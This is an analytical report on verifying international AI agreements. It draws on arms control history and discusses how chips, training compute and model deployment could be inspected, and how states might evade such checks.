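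The two arrangements in the table that depended most on third parties collapsed soonest, but this may be because third parties go to the worst conflicts. *Interstate Peacekeeping* (Fortna 2004) examined this problem with data on 48 ceasefires in wars between states from 1946 to 1997. War had resumed after 21 of them by the end of that period.

Fortna found that the presence of peacekeepers cut the risk of a new war by more than 85 per cent, after she controlled for how the last war ended, the two sides' history of conflict, their relative power and other factors. Without these controls, war broke out again in more than half of the cases where peacekeepers were present and in only a fifth of those where they were not. But peacekeepers were much more likely to arrive after a war that ended in a draw than after one that ended in a clear victory, and draws produce a more fragile peace. Unarmed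 monitors did almost as well as armed troops, and the size of the mission made no measurable difference.

Fortna suggests that a few unarmed officers, though they cannot stop an army, help in other ways, such as establishing who fired first. They also give a government somewhere to complain after a minor attack, so it can respond without shooting back or looking weak.

Fortna's *Scraps of Paper* (2003) finds that demilitarised zones, explicit guarantees from outside powers and joint commissions for settling disputes also helped peace last. Fortna's *Peace Time* finds that states usually invest more in such measures when peace is hardest to keep, which is the opposite of what would be expected if states signed strong agreements only when peace would have lasted anyway.

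These results are the best statistical evidence available, but the sample is small, and 19 of the 48 ceasefires come from the Arab–Israeli wars. Fortna could control only for differences she could measure. Some arrangements have also failed, including the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine, which CSIS's *What Would a Ceasefire in Ukraine Look Like* takes as evidence that unarmed monitors and vague buffer zones do not stop fighting. One failure does not refute a finding about probabilities, but Fortna's data end in 1997, long before Minsk.

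Fortna also measured how long peace lasted, not how long inspection did, and the Korean armistice has outlived the port inspections by 70 years. Still, her work suggests a fairer reading of Korea and Istanbul, which is that enemies may turn to outsiders when they are too hostile to inspect each other without help, and that such arrangements would be fragile under any design.

### Who inspects in 31 agreements

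The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements signed between 1959 and 2015. In April 2026 about 60 practitioners, researchers and students spent two days analysing it for lessons about AI. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches*, counted 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 31 agreements. (Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who used the same data, give the number of agreements as 33.)

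Of the 61 mechanisms in agreements between two parties, 58 were party-on-party. Of the 38 in larger agreements, 20 were party-on-party, a body created by the treaty ran 10, and an existing outside body ran 8. The difference is partly practical, because two states can arrange to visit each other, but a treaty with 100 members has 4,950 possible pairs.

Institutions ran 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, but only 21 per cent of all mechanisms. A neutral inspector should help most when one state accuses another, because the accused state cannot so easily dismiss the result as a rival's propaganda. However, these figures count rights to inspect, not inspections that took place. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that states tend not to demand a challenge inspection when a great power backs the suspected violator. They therefore propose automatic triggers for AI inspections, such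 as unusual computing activity, so that no government has to make the accusation.

One treaty often contains several of the 99 mechanisms, so they are not independent decisions. The figure of 58 out of 61 may partly reflect how often Washington and Moscow built on their own earlier treaties. It shows what pairs of states have usually chosen, but not whether their choice worked better than the alternatives.

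Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, used the same database to score the intensity of verification in each agreement from 0 to 100. The score combines six things:

- the number of mechanisms
- how deep the inspectors' access goes
- whether inspections are automatic
- how many phases of a weapon's life they cover
- whether the inspectors are independent
- whether the agreement provides for national technical means

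The team chose the weights itself. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access have the highest weights, at 2 each, followed by automatic triggers and phase coverage at 1.5 each. Readers can adjust the weights in an online tool and see how the ranking changes.

With the team's own weights, START I scores 59, New START 57, the INF Treaty 54 and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran 49. Open Skies scores 36 and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, 19. Agreements on more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher on average than the rest, with large exceptions. Wan and colleagues think the politics of each negotiation explains these exceptions better than the weapon's danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, had similar reasons to demand strict checks and similar power to insist on them.

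The ranking is plausible, but different weights could change the order of treaties with close scores. A high score also does not indicate how long a system will last. New START has the second-highest score, but its inspections stopped after nine years, while the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which has no inspectors, was still working after fifty years.

### Missed cheating and political endings

Inspectors' failure to catch cheating, which critics of inspection often worry about, clearly contributed to the end of only one of the seven arrangements, the one in Korea. Even there, the UN Command had a second motive, which was to rearm.

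The other arrangements ended for reasons that had little to do with hidden violations. Russia let the grain deal lapse in a dispute over its own exports, and India suspended the Indus treaty over terrorism. Russia made no secret of its restrictions on Open Skies flights. INF inspections ended 13 years before the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile, so the alleged test was not something inspectors had missed.

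New START inspections ended over the war in Ukraine, but the war may not have been the only cause. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, nuclear arms control was already precarious before the invasion. The INF Treaty had ended, and the United States and Russia had both left the Open Skies Treaty. It is impossible to know how much longer inspections would have lasted without the war.

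Better sensors would not have prevented these political endings, nor would they solve the problem that a government may know about a violation and do little. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is "loath to call out" violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and so keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The INF Treaty gives this some support, since five years passed between the public accusation and the American withdrawal. But leaving a treaty can hurt the country that leaves, as it hurt the United States with Open Skies.

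### Access that exposes weakness

The seven cases are also biased because the two sides reached some agreement in every one, so we cannot learn from them why most rivals never let inspectors in. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) studies failed negotiations as well as successful ones, and attributes the rarity of agreements to the tradeoff between transparency and security.

They build a mathematical model of two states. One could secretly arm, and the other wants to be sure that it doesn't. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other side detects it with probability τ. A state that is caught loses a reward *S*, the most the other side would offer for good behaviour. *G* is how much better off a successful cheat would be than one facing punishment. Leaving aside the discount on future payoffs, cheating does not pay if

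(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the chance of exposure multiplied by what the cheating state would lose. A successful attempt counts as exposure because the new weapons soon become obvious. The more a state could gain by cheating, the more closely its rival has to watch it. If λ is 0.1, *k* is 1 and *S* is 20, monitors need an 11 per cent chance of detecting each failed attempt when *G* is 50, and a 67 per cent chance when *G* is 150.

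Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement. Inspectors must not learn so much that their government would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of inspection will suit both sides. If inspection revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would be possible however great the temptation to cheat, because the inspected state could safely open up until its rival was satisfied.

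Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspectors, because battleships took years to build in the open and spies could count them. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, and Britain resisted inspection. A British minister worried that it would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning how far military stocks had fallen. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

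In Iraq the two kinds of information were even harder to separate. The security office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected him, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. A third party could in theory solve this by reporting only whether the state was complying. But the CIA reportedly infiltrated the UN teams in Iraq, which is what a suspicious host would fear.

The INF Treaty is weaker evidence. Coe and Vaynman argue that the talks succeeded once both sides judged that inspectors posed a mild risk. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were protecting bureaucratic excess and incompetence more than real secrets. But Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power changed much else at the same time. According to a summary by the New Books Network, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest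 can itself make arms control possible, an explanation that also fits the INF Treaty.

The theory explains the end of New START inspections well. The security requirement can become stricter without any change to the treaty, as it did once Ukraine began striking Russian bomber bases. The theory is less helpful for the Indus and the Black Sea, where inspection exposed almost nothing. Russia and India cut back those inspections to withhold something the other side needed, not to protect secrets.

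### Technologies mixed with civilian industry

How much inspectors need to see depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) consider how easily an outsider can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely it is used across the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need more access if military and civilian versions look alike. If the technology is widely used, that access reveals more about the rest of the armed forces and the economy.

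They applied these questions to 24 technologies. Some changed over time, which gave them 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Used widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles from 1970; few obstacles to agreement (2 cases) | Warships, tanks, aircraft; agreements with limited inspection or none (16 cases) |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear fuel production; agreements with intrusive inspection (6 cases) | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites after 1970; almost no agreements (5 cases) |

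Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone", and the only agreement in it is the Biological Weapons Convention. The purpose of a nuclear fuel plant is almost as hard to determine, since the same plant can make fuel for a power station or a bomb. But states could admit inspectors because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little else about their armed forces.

Anti-satellite weapons are their best example of the dead zone. American and Soviet negotiators failed to ban them in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and the Soviet side wanted the American Space Shuttle banned as a weapon. American officials thought that inspecting satellites would reveal too much about US forces. Bad relations alone cannot explain the failure, because the same two governments signed missile treaties in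 1979 and 1987.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone and predict "insurmountable challenges" for efforts to control it, because military and civilian systems may look the same from outside and states will not want to reveal software that they use everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of capabilities, roughly as the Incidents at Sea Agreement does. Under that approach, however, a state can respond only after the damage is done.

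Their prediction goes beyond their data. They counted only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and deliberately left out components such as microprocessors. They say including these components would have strengthened their result, because no agreements limit them. But they also acknowledge that states had little reason to seek such limits, so the absence of agreements is weak evidence about whether inspection could work.

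Computing hardware may also be easier to check than software. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places the large clusters of chips that train AI models somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. The clusters are big industrial installations, but the same cluster can serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes.

Daley complicates Coe and Vaynman's argument by noting that the AI tools that help a monitor spot a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. Records of when chips were busy, for example, might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A state that fears this will share less, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand further access. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

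## Checking compute commitments in data centres

To check a compute commitment, inspectors first have to know where the chips are. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe a low-technology and a high-technology way to locate them. In the first, foreign inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This could begin almost immediately if the host let them in. In the second, each chip, or a small processor attached to it, sends a signed message proving roughly where it is. This attestation requires no visits and need not reveal an exact address, but chips would probably need better protection against tampering first.

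### A visit to a declared data centre

No treaty yet lets rival states inspect each other's data centres. The closest existing practice is the inspection of exported American chips, which Avellar and Grunewald describe in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. A joint team of American and Chinese officials could follow much the same steps.

Before the visit, the operator would give inspectors a list of its chips with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping and receiving records, and the names of the people who would meet them. The chip list matters most, because inspectors can't tell whether a chip is missing unless they know it should be there. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export rules, often has no such list. Its records show how many chips a customer has received over the years, not how many are in the building now.

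At the site, the inspectors would choose a random sample of chips from the list, find each one and read its serial number. They would also need to choose racks at random and check that every chip in them was on the list. Otherwise the host could keep undeclared chips in a declared building.

Serial-number stickers can be put on fake equipment. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used dummy servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment already in China. During an inspection, one of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check the credentials of everyone they meet, examine the labels for tampering and make sure the equipment works.

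A government could go further than smugglers and alter the chips. To detect this, inspectors would have to scan a chip's circuits and compare them with the design, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an auditing framework whose highest level includes taking sample chips apart and monitoring continuously for deception. The framework's designers call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

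Before leaving, the team could put tamper-evident seals on the racks, install cameras at the exits and read the power meters. If a building with 10,000 declared chips drew enough electricity for 20,000, the inspectors would have good reason to ask why. But Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, warn that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. Devices that record the traffic between chips would show more, but engineers are still testing them. The visit would end with a factual report signed by both sides, as at the missile bases.

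Inspectors could therefore count chips and seal racks today. Finding out what the chips have calculated would take equipment that exists only as prototypes.

Visits are too expensive to be routine, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest cheaper checks between visits. One is a video tour, but the operator could stage it or generate the footage with AI. An inspector could also demand that the owner send back a particular chip at short notice, which is difficult if the owner has sold it.

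A third option is to locate a chip by timing its replies to trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of the server. It can delay its reply to appear further away, but it cannot appear closer than it is. Avellar and Grunewald think this could work within about a year, using features that chips already have. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious, because anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Their disagreement is largely about who is cheating. A smuggler may be unable to extract the key, but a government with its own chip laboratories is much more likely to succeed.

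### Sampling 100,000 chips

Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips and 1 per cent of them, or 1,000, are missing. Each chip that inspectors pick at random has a 99 per cent chance of being present. The chance that *n* checks find at least one gap is about

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If one per cent of the chips are missing, checking 299 at random gives inspectors a 95 per cent chance of discovering that at least one is gone. The number of checks needed depends much more on the share missing than on the total number of chips, so 299 would work almost as well for a million chips. If a tenth were missing, 29 checks would be enough, but if only a thousandth were missing, inspectors would need about 3,000.

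The calculation assumes that the host cannot predict the sample. If the inspectors named their 299 chips a day early, the host might have time to bring back any that were missing. It also assumes that every check works. If half of all dummy chips fooled the inspectors, the sample would have to double to about 600. A missing chip does not prove cheating, because chips break and are sent away for repair. The operator would have to record each removal, as both sides in Korea were supposed to do with worn-out weapons.

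Random checks of this kind cannot find an undeclared site, because the inspectors draw their sample from the declaration. A secret building with 50,000 chips would not change the result.

### The time between checks

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the operator uses 40 per cent of that capacity, 100,000 chips perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. A site of this size is large but not extraordinary. Epoch AI estimates that the world had the equivalent of about 16 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025.

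If an agreement banned runs above 10²⁶ operations and inspectors came every six months, the host could finish six forbidden runs between visits. Inspectors would have to come more often than every 29 days to have a chance of catching a run in progress, and chips twice as fast would halve that interval. Daley points out that if a violation is found only after a state has trained and copied the model, its rival learns of the violation but gets no warning. A large site therefore needs continuous records.

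Scher and Thiergart use the term "compute accounting" for one way of keeping such records, in which the operator logs every job its chips run. If the verifiers can confirm the log, they can add up the chip-hours it doesn't cover and check whether these would be enough for a forbidden run. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours, and a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 69 million.

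In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a similar log for AI companies, to show how much of their compute goes into making AI more capable. Each entry would record the chip-hours used, who ran the job, and the model and data involved, and an outside auditor would check the totals. Dean and Larsen think the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

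If a treaty's accounts had the same margin, 4.3 million chip-hours a month would be uncertain, enough for about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The accounts could therefore rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ operations within the month, but not one of 10²⁴. A cheat could also reach 10²⁶ operations by using the uncertain chip-hours every month for about 16 months.

Verifiers could test the log by re-running a random part of the declared work and comparing the results. They would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

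Another approach is to make large training runs impractical. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while a chip running a trained model to answer questions sends out only text. Engineers could give a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. MIRI's *Summary* of their paper prefers chips that can run models but cannot train them. Existing chips for running models don't qualify, because a determined state might still train on them.

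### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into checking that a state has accurately declared its uses of compute and checking that it has no undeclared ones. A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so if one part of the system is easy to evade, the other checks add little. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could cover the whole problem.

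| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of what they run | Reveals the most about how chips are used | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
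| Analog sensors | Sensors such as power meters estimate total use, and secure computers re-run samples | Can be added to existing chips | Probably needs trusted computers and new sensors |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | Ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with many precedents | Staff may lie convincingly |
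| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | May need no consent | Hard for anyone else to confirm |

The three layers that rely on people could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work. The three that rely on hardware could eventually be much more precise, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until research advances considerably.

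The six layers are also not fully independent. Network taps and analog sensors would probably both need computers that the two sides had jointly secured. If Washington and Beijing could not agree on how to build these computers, they would lose much of both layers.

Some of the hardware work has begun. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes its own pilot, which uses network taps and re-running on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A startup called Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including the failures. These tests are useful, but checking one rack is much easier than checking a site with 100,000 chips when a government is trying to cheat.

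### Filterability

Daley proposes a requirement called filterability to limit the secrets revealed by monitoring. A check should show whether a state is complying and as little else as possible. The inspected side should also be able to confirm what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than having to rely on a promise to ignore other information.

Covers on missile warheads let inspectors count the warheads without seeing their design. Counting chips in a data centre is similar, because the host has already declared the number and inspectors learn little more than the layout of the building.

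Power and network readings are much harder to filter, because they also show when a laboratory is busy. An information barrier like those designed for warheads could keep the detailed readings inside the data centre and send out only "within the limit" or "over the limit". The host could keep a copy of every message, but both sides would still have to trust the device.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot. If inspectors could choose a new threshold for each question, 20 answers would be enough to identify one value among about a million. The two governments would have to agree on the questions beforehand and limit how often inspectors could ask them. Daley wants engineers to test what a system leaks when someone repeats a question or combines the answers with other data.

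Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks. Daley does not think this proves that a whole inspection system would be safe from a hostile government. An agreement also can't control what else the rival learns from its satellites and spies.

### Looking for undeclared sites

To find hidden chips, Scher and Thiergart would rely more on tracking chips than on searching for buildings. Secret data centres may be hard to spot, and several small ones can work together, but only a few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors could record new chips at the factory and follow them through sales and shipping records to a declared site.

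Older chips are a bigger problem, because nobody recorded all of them when they were new. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, so governments could not ignore the existing stock even if new production soon dwarfed it. This is convincing for a strict limit on training, which someone could break with a few thousand old chips.

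Electricity use can also help reveal large data centres. With cooling and other equipment, 100,000 H100s need very roughly 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites and grid operators. A thousand need only about 1.4 megawatts, which could be mistaken for ordinary industrial use.

Wasil and colleagues list other sources of evidence and ways a state might defeat them. Infrared satellite images can show the heat from a data centre, but the state could build underground or pump the heat into a lake. Customs data can reveal a surge in chip imports, but not chips made at home. Banks can report large purchases of hardware, but shell companies can hide the buyer. A state would find it harder to defeat all these methods than any one of them. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to their six layers of verification.

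Insiders may be the best source of information about a small site. If 500 people knew about a secret data centre and each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be over 99 per cent. If only 50 knew, it would be about 40 per cent. These figures are probably too high, because people do not decide independently and a government would choose loyal staff and frighten them. But the risk would still grow with the number of people who knew, so a state would want to keep such a project small.

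A state could also do forbidden research on a few hidden chips and then use the results to train a model in a large, monitored data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes this risk and suggests that inspectors review training on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods, which would require much more access than counting chips.

When these clues point to a building, inspectors still have to go inside. An agreement would therefore need to allow challenge inspections as well as visits to declared sites.

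### Where to set the limit

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that believes AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction. Its draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Owners would have to keep any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.

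Existing laws set higher thresholds and do not ban training above them. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the EU requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California requires developers to disclose information and report incidents above 10²⁶. The table shows how long different numbers of chips would take to reach each threshold, at the same speed and rate of use as before.

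| Operations | What happens there | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI's monitoring begins | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's ban begins | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | EU rules | 50 years | 9.5 months | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | California rules | 500 years | 8 years | 29 days |

The 16-chip limit makes sense on these figures, because a single group of that size would need five years to break the ban. The table also shows that inspection depends heavily on the threshold. The 1,000 chips missing in the sampling example would hardly matter under a limit of 10²⁶, but they could be used to break MIRI's limit in a month.

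MIRI chose low thresholds because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model. Under the ban, a developer could keep using the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, but could not train another model on that scale.

### Compute as a measure of capability

A limit on training operations is useful only if more operations mean a more capable model. This was once a reasonable rule of thumb but has become less reliable. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss some highly capable models (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Since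 June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for regulating large developers.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's strongest models used more compute. Nesov's reading is fair, and a limit of 10²⁶ might still catch the largest runs, but it would miss models close to the frontier. A limit of 10²⁵ would catch more of them, but inspectors would have to watch far more sites. At that level, 10,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in 29 days.

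Any fixed limit also weakens as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁴ in a little over four years. At a factor of six, the same drop would take about two and a half years. McCandlish expects AI to take over more of the research on training methods, which could speed up progress even if training runs don't grow.

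Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold on its own, according to the same estimate. States could lower the limit every year to keep up with steady gains, but a jump would come with little warning. For this reason, the MIRI draft would also restrict research into better training methods. Inspectors could interview the researchers, but checking what people are thinking about would be much harder than counting chips.

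Developers can increasingly distribute the training of one model across chips in many separate places, with much less communication between them than before. Rahman finds that this weakens rules that apply only to large clusters, including MIRI's 16-chip limit, although training becomes less efficient as developers spread the work over more sites. Rahman's suggestions include tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers, examining financial records and registering clusters by their memory as well as their speed. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) adds that monitoring internet traffic might reveal a distributed training run, but only if cloud companies share information. It is uncertain how likely anyone is to attempt such a run.

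Some companies have discussed limiting a model's measured performance instead. Kaplan (2026) responds to one such proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. This measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems. Radar Digital reported that three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. A limit on total operations is better in this respect if it counts both stages.

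Compute still has a practical advantage over these measures. Daley defends verifying compute in the near term because a large training run needs chips, power and coordination, and leaves evidence before the model is finished. Capability tests usually can't be run until there is a model to test.

A state can also improve a model's results after training by letting it use more compute on each problem, as reasoning models do. A limit on training runs would not cover these gains. To regulate them, inspectors would need to know which models the chips were running and what for.

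## Checking deployment commitments

To check a deployment commitment, inspectors need evidence of which model is running and what people are using it for. Counting chips does not provide this, because a rack serving a model that has passed every safety test looks the same as a rack serving an untested one.

### From tested models to human decisions

The easiest promise to check is that declared data centres serve only models that have passed an agreed test, because inspectors have a yes-or-no question to answer about whether the weights in use are the ones the testers approved.

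A promise to keep a named safeguard switched on is slightly harder to check. Suppose the safeguard is a filter that blocks answers about growing dangerous viruses. The filter is software, like the model, so inspectors can check it in much the same way. But the operator could switch it off for a few favoured customers, and it may work poorly even when it is on.

Whether a model is being used in a military role, such as choosing targets, depends on who is asking and why. A request for the fastest route for 40 lorries could come from an army or a supermarket, and the model would do much the same calculation for both. To tell the difference, an inspector would have to read the requests and know who sent them, and an army is very unlikely to allow that.

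A promise to leave certain decisions to humans is the hardest to check because it concerns people as well as machines. A computer log can show that an officer pressed "approve", but not whether the officer considered the decision first.

### Fingerprints, records and re-runs

Technical checks on the easier promises start with a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. Changing a single weight in the model changes the hash completely, but nobody can recover the weights from the hash. The testers compute the hash of each model they approve, and the operator promises to serve only models whose hashes are on the approved list.

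The operator then records every job's input, output, model hash and settings, including the random numbers the model used to choose between possible words. The operator immediately gives the other side a hash of the record. The hash does not reveal the customer's question, but it prevents the operator from rewriting the record later without detection.

Later, the checking side picks records at random. The operator loads the recorded input and the model into a trusted computer, which confirms the model's hash, runs the job again and compares the new output with the recorded one. If they match, the approved model almost certainly produced the recorded output, because a different model would rarely produce the same long output word for word.

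An honest operator may still fail the comparison. Chips round the results of their calculations, and the same sum done in a different order can round differently. That can change one word of an answer and then everything after it. The operator can make its system exactly repeatable, which may slow it down, or the two sides can accept close matches, which can let some cheating go undetected.

Re-running only a sample of the answers reduces the computing needed. The arithmetic is the same as for missing chips, so 10,000 clean checks would give the checking side 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.03 per cent of the answers broke the rule. But a tiny share can matter much more here than it does with chips. For a service that gives a billion answers a day, 0.03 per cent is 300,000 answers. If only 1,000 of the billion were forbidden, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 1 per cent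 chance of including any of them. Sampling can show that a company has not replaced its main model with an untested one, but it is poor at finding small-scale secret use. Choosing suspicious-looking records instead of random ones would help, provided the operator had described the jobs honestly.

All of this assumes the records are complete. An operator with an unmonitored cable could send answers out through it without recording them.

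### Whose computers to trust

The computer that re-runs a job has to hold the model's weights and the customer's question while it works, so each side has good reason to worry about who built it.

Harack and colleagues call their jointly vetted facility a mutually verified data centre. It would run calculations without revealing the private data in them, and would work alongside the special hardware they propose for ordinary data centres. One version would be on neutral ground, as the grain inspections were. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers can train large models across many small sites, training methods improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover even that work.

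A shared facility would give both governments the same results, but both would have to trust its chips. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuit that ordinary optical inspection would find. The shared instruments for confirming warheads raised the same fear of sabotage.

In a draft scheme, Naci Çankaya assumes that rivals will probably never agree on a chip they both trust. Each side brings its own computers, which exchange data with the other side's only as light. A glass splitter with no electronics divides the signal in the data centre's outgoing cable and sends a copy of every answer to a computer owned by the checking side.

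This computer calculates hashes of the traffic in fixed slices, because finding where one answer ends and the next begins would take a more complicated machine that would be harder to trust. Its messages home go through the operator, who calculates the same hashes and can confirm that they match.

The operator keeps the inputs for an agreed period, along with a short description of each job. The checking government can then ask to examine any output, even thousands of times a day. The operator sends the model and the original input to a sealed room inside the data centre, where a computer from each side re-runs the job. The government's computer can analyse the answer in any way, such as searching it for bomb-making instructions, but it can send out only a signed verdict. If the job fails the check, the treaty could provide for review by a neutral party's computer or by human inspectors.

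| | Mutually verified data centre | Çankaya's draft |
|---|---|---|
| What re-runs the jobs | Computers that both sides have examined | One computer from each side, in a sealed room |
| What the inspected state must trust | The shared computers will not leak its models | The visiting computers cannot secretly send anything out |
| What the checking state must trust | Nobody has rigged the shared computers or the devices in ordinary data centres | Every answer leaving the building passes through the splitter |
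| What the checking state learns | Ideally, only the result of each check | Hashes, descriptions of jobs, and verdicts |

Çankaya's scheme deals better with distrust of chips, but it depends heavily on physical security. Someone could lay a second cable or carry answers out on a drive, so inspectors would still need to search the building and seal parts of it. The signed messages could also leak information, because the operator can recalculate a hash but not the other side's signature, and some signature methods leave room for a few hidden characters. The two sides would have to choose a method that does not. The operator would probably also want to destroy the visiting computers rather than let them be taken home, because they would have handled its secrets.

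Neither system existed in late 2026. The closest test was Amodo's pilot on a single rack of chips. Çankaya's scheme uses off-the-shelf parts, such as splitters and light sensors, but nobody has yet combined them cheaply for a whole data centre. The shared facility also needs political agreement on where to put it and who may enter.

### Copies outside the inspected building

Even a perfect check on a data centre would show only what happened there. It could prove that an approved model gave certain answers, but it could not detect an unapproved model running somewhere else.

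Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte per weight, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Eight Nvidia H200 chips have enough memory to run it, as do 16 of the older H100s, the largest group that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. A group that small could not serve millions of customers, but a military headquarters planning an operation might need only a few thousand answers a day. Even the strictest chip limit proposed in detail would therefore leave enough unmonitored chips to run a secret military copy.

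Inspectors who watch an operator delete a model learn nothing about how many other copies exist. This is an important difference from the missile treaties, where an SS-20 was gone once Soviet crews had destroyed it in front of American inspectors.

Deployment commitments are harder to check when a model's weights are public. Once a developer has released the weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek did with R1, nobody can recall the copies. Users can retrain their copies to remove safeguards, which also changes the model's fingerprint. A government could still promise that its own data centres would not serve the model, but it could not promise that the model was out of use.

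Commitments about weapons and other mobile devices are even harder to verify. Harack and colleagues rate detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons as verifiable only to a "very limited" degree today, and to a "limited" degree after five years of serious work. They blame technical limits and political sensitivity. Their judgement is telling because they are optimistic about data centres even under their pessimistic assumptions.

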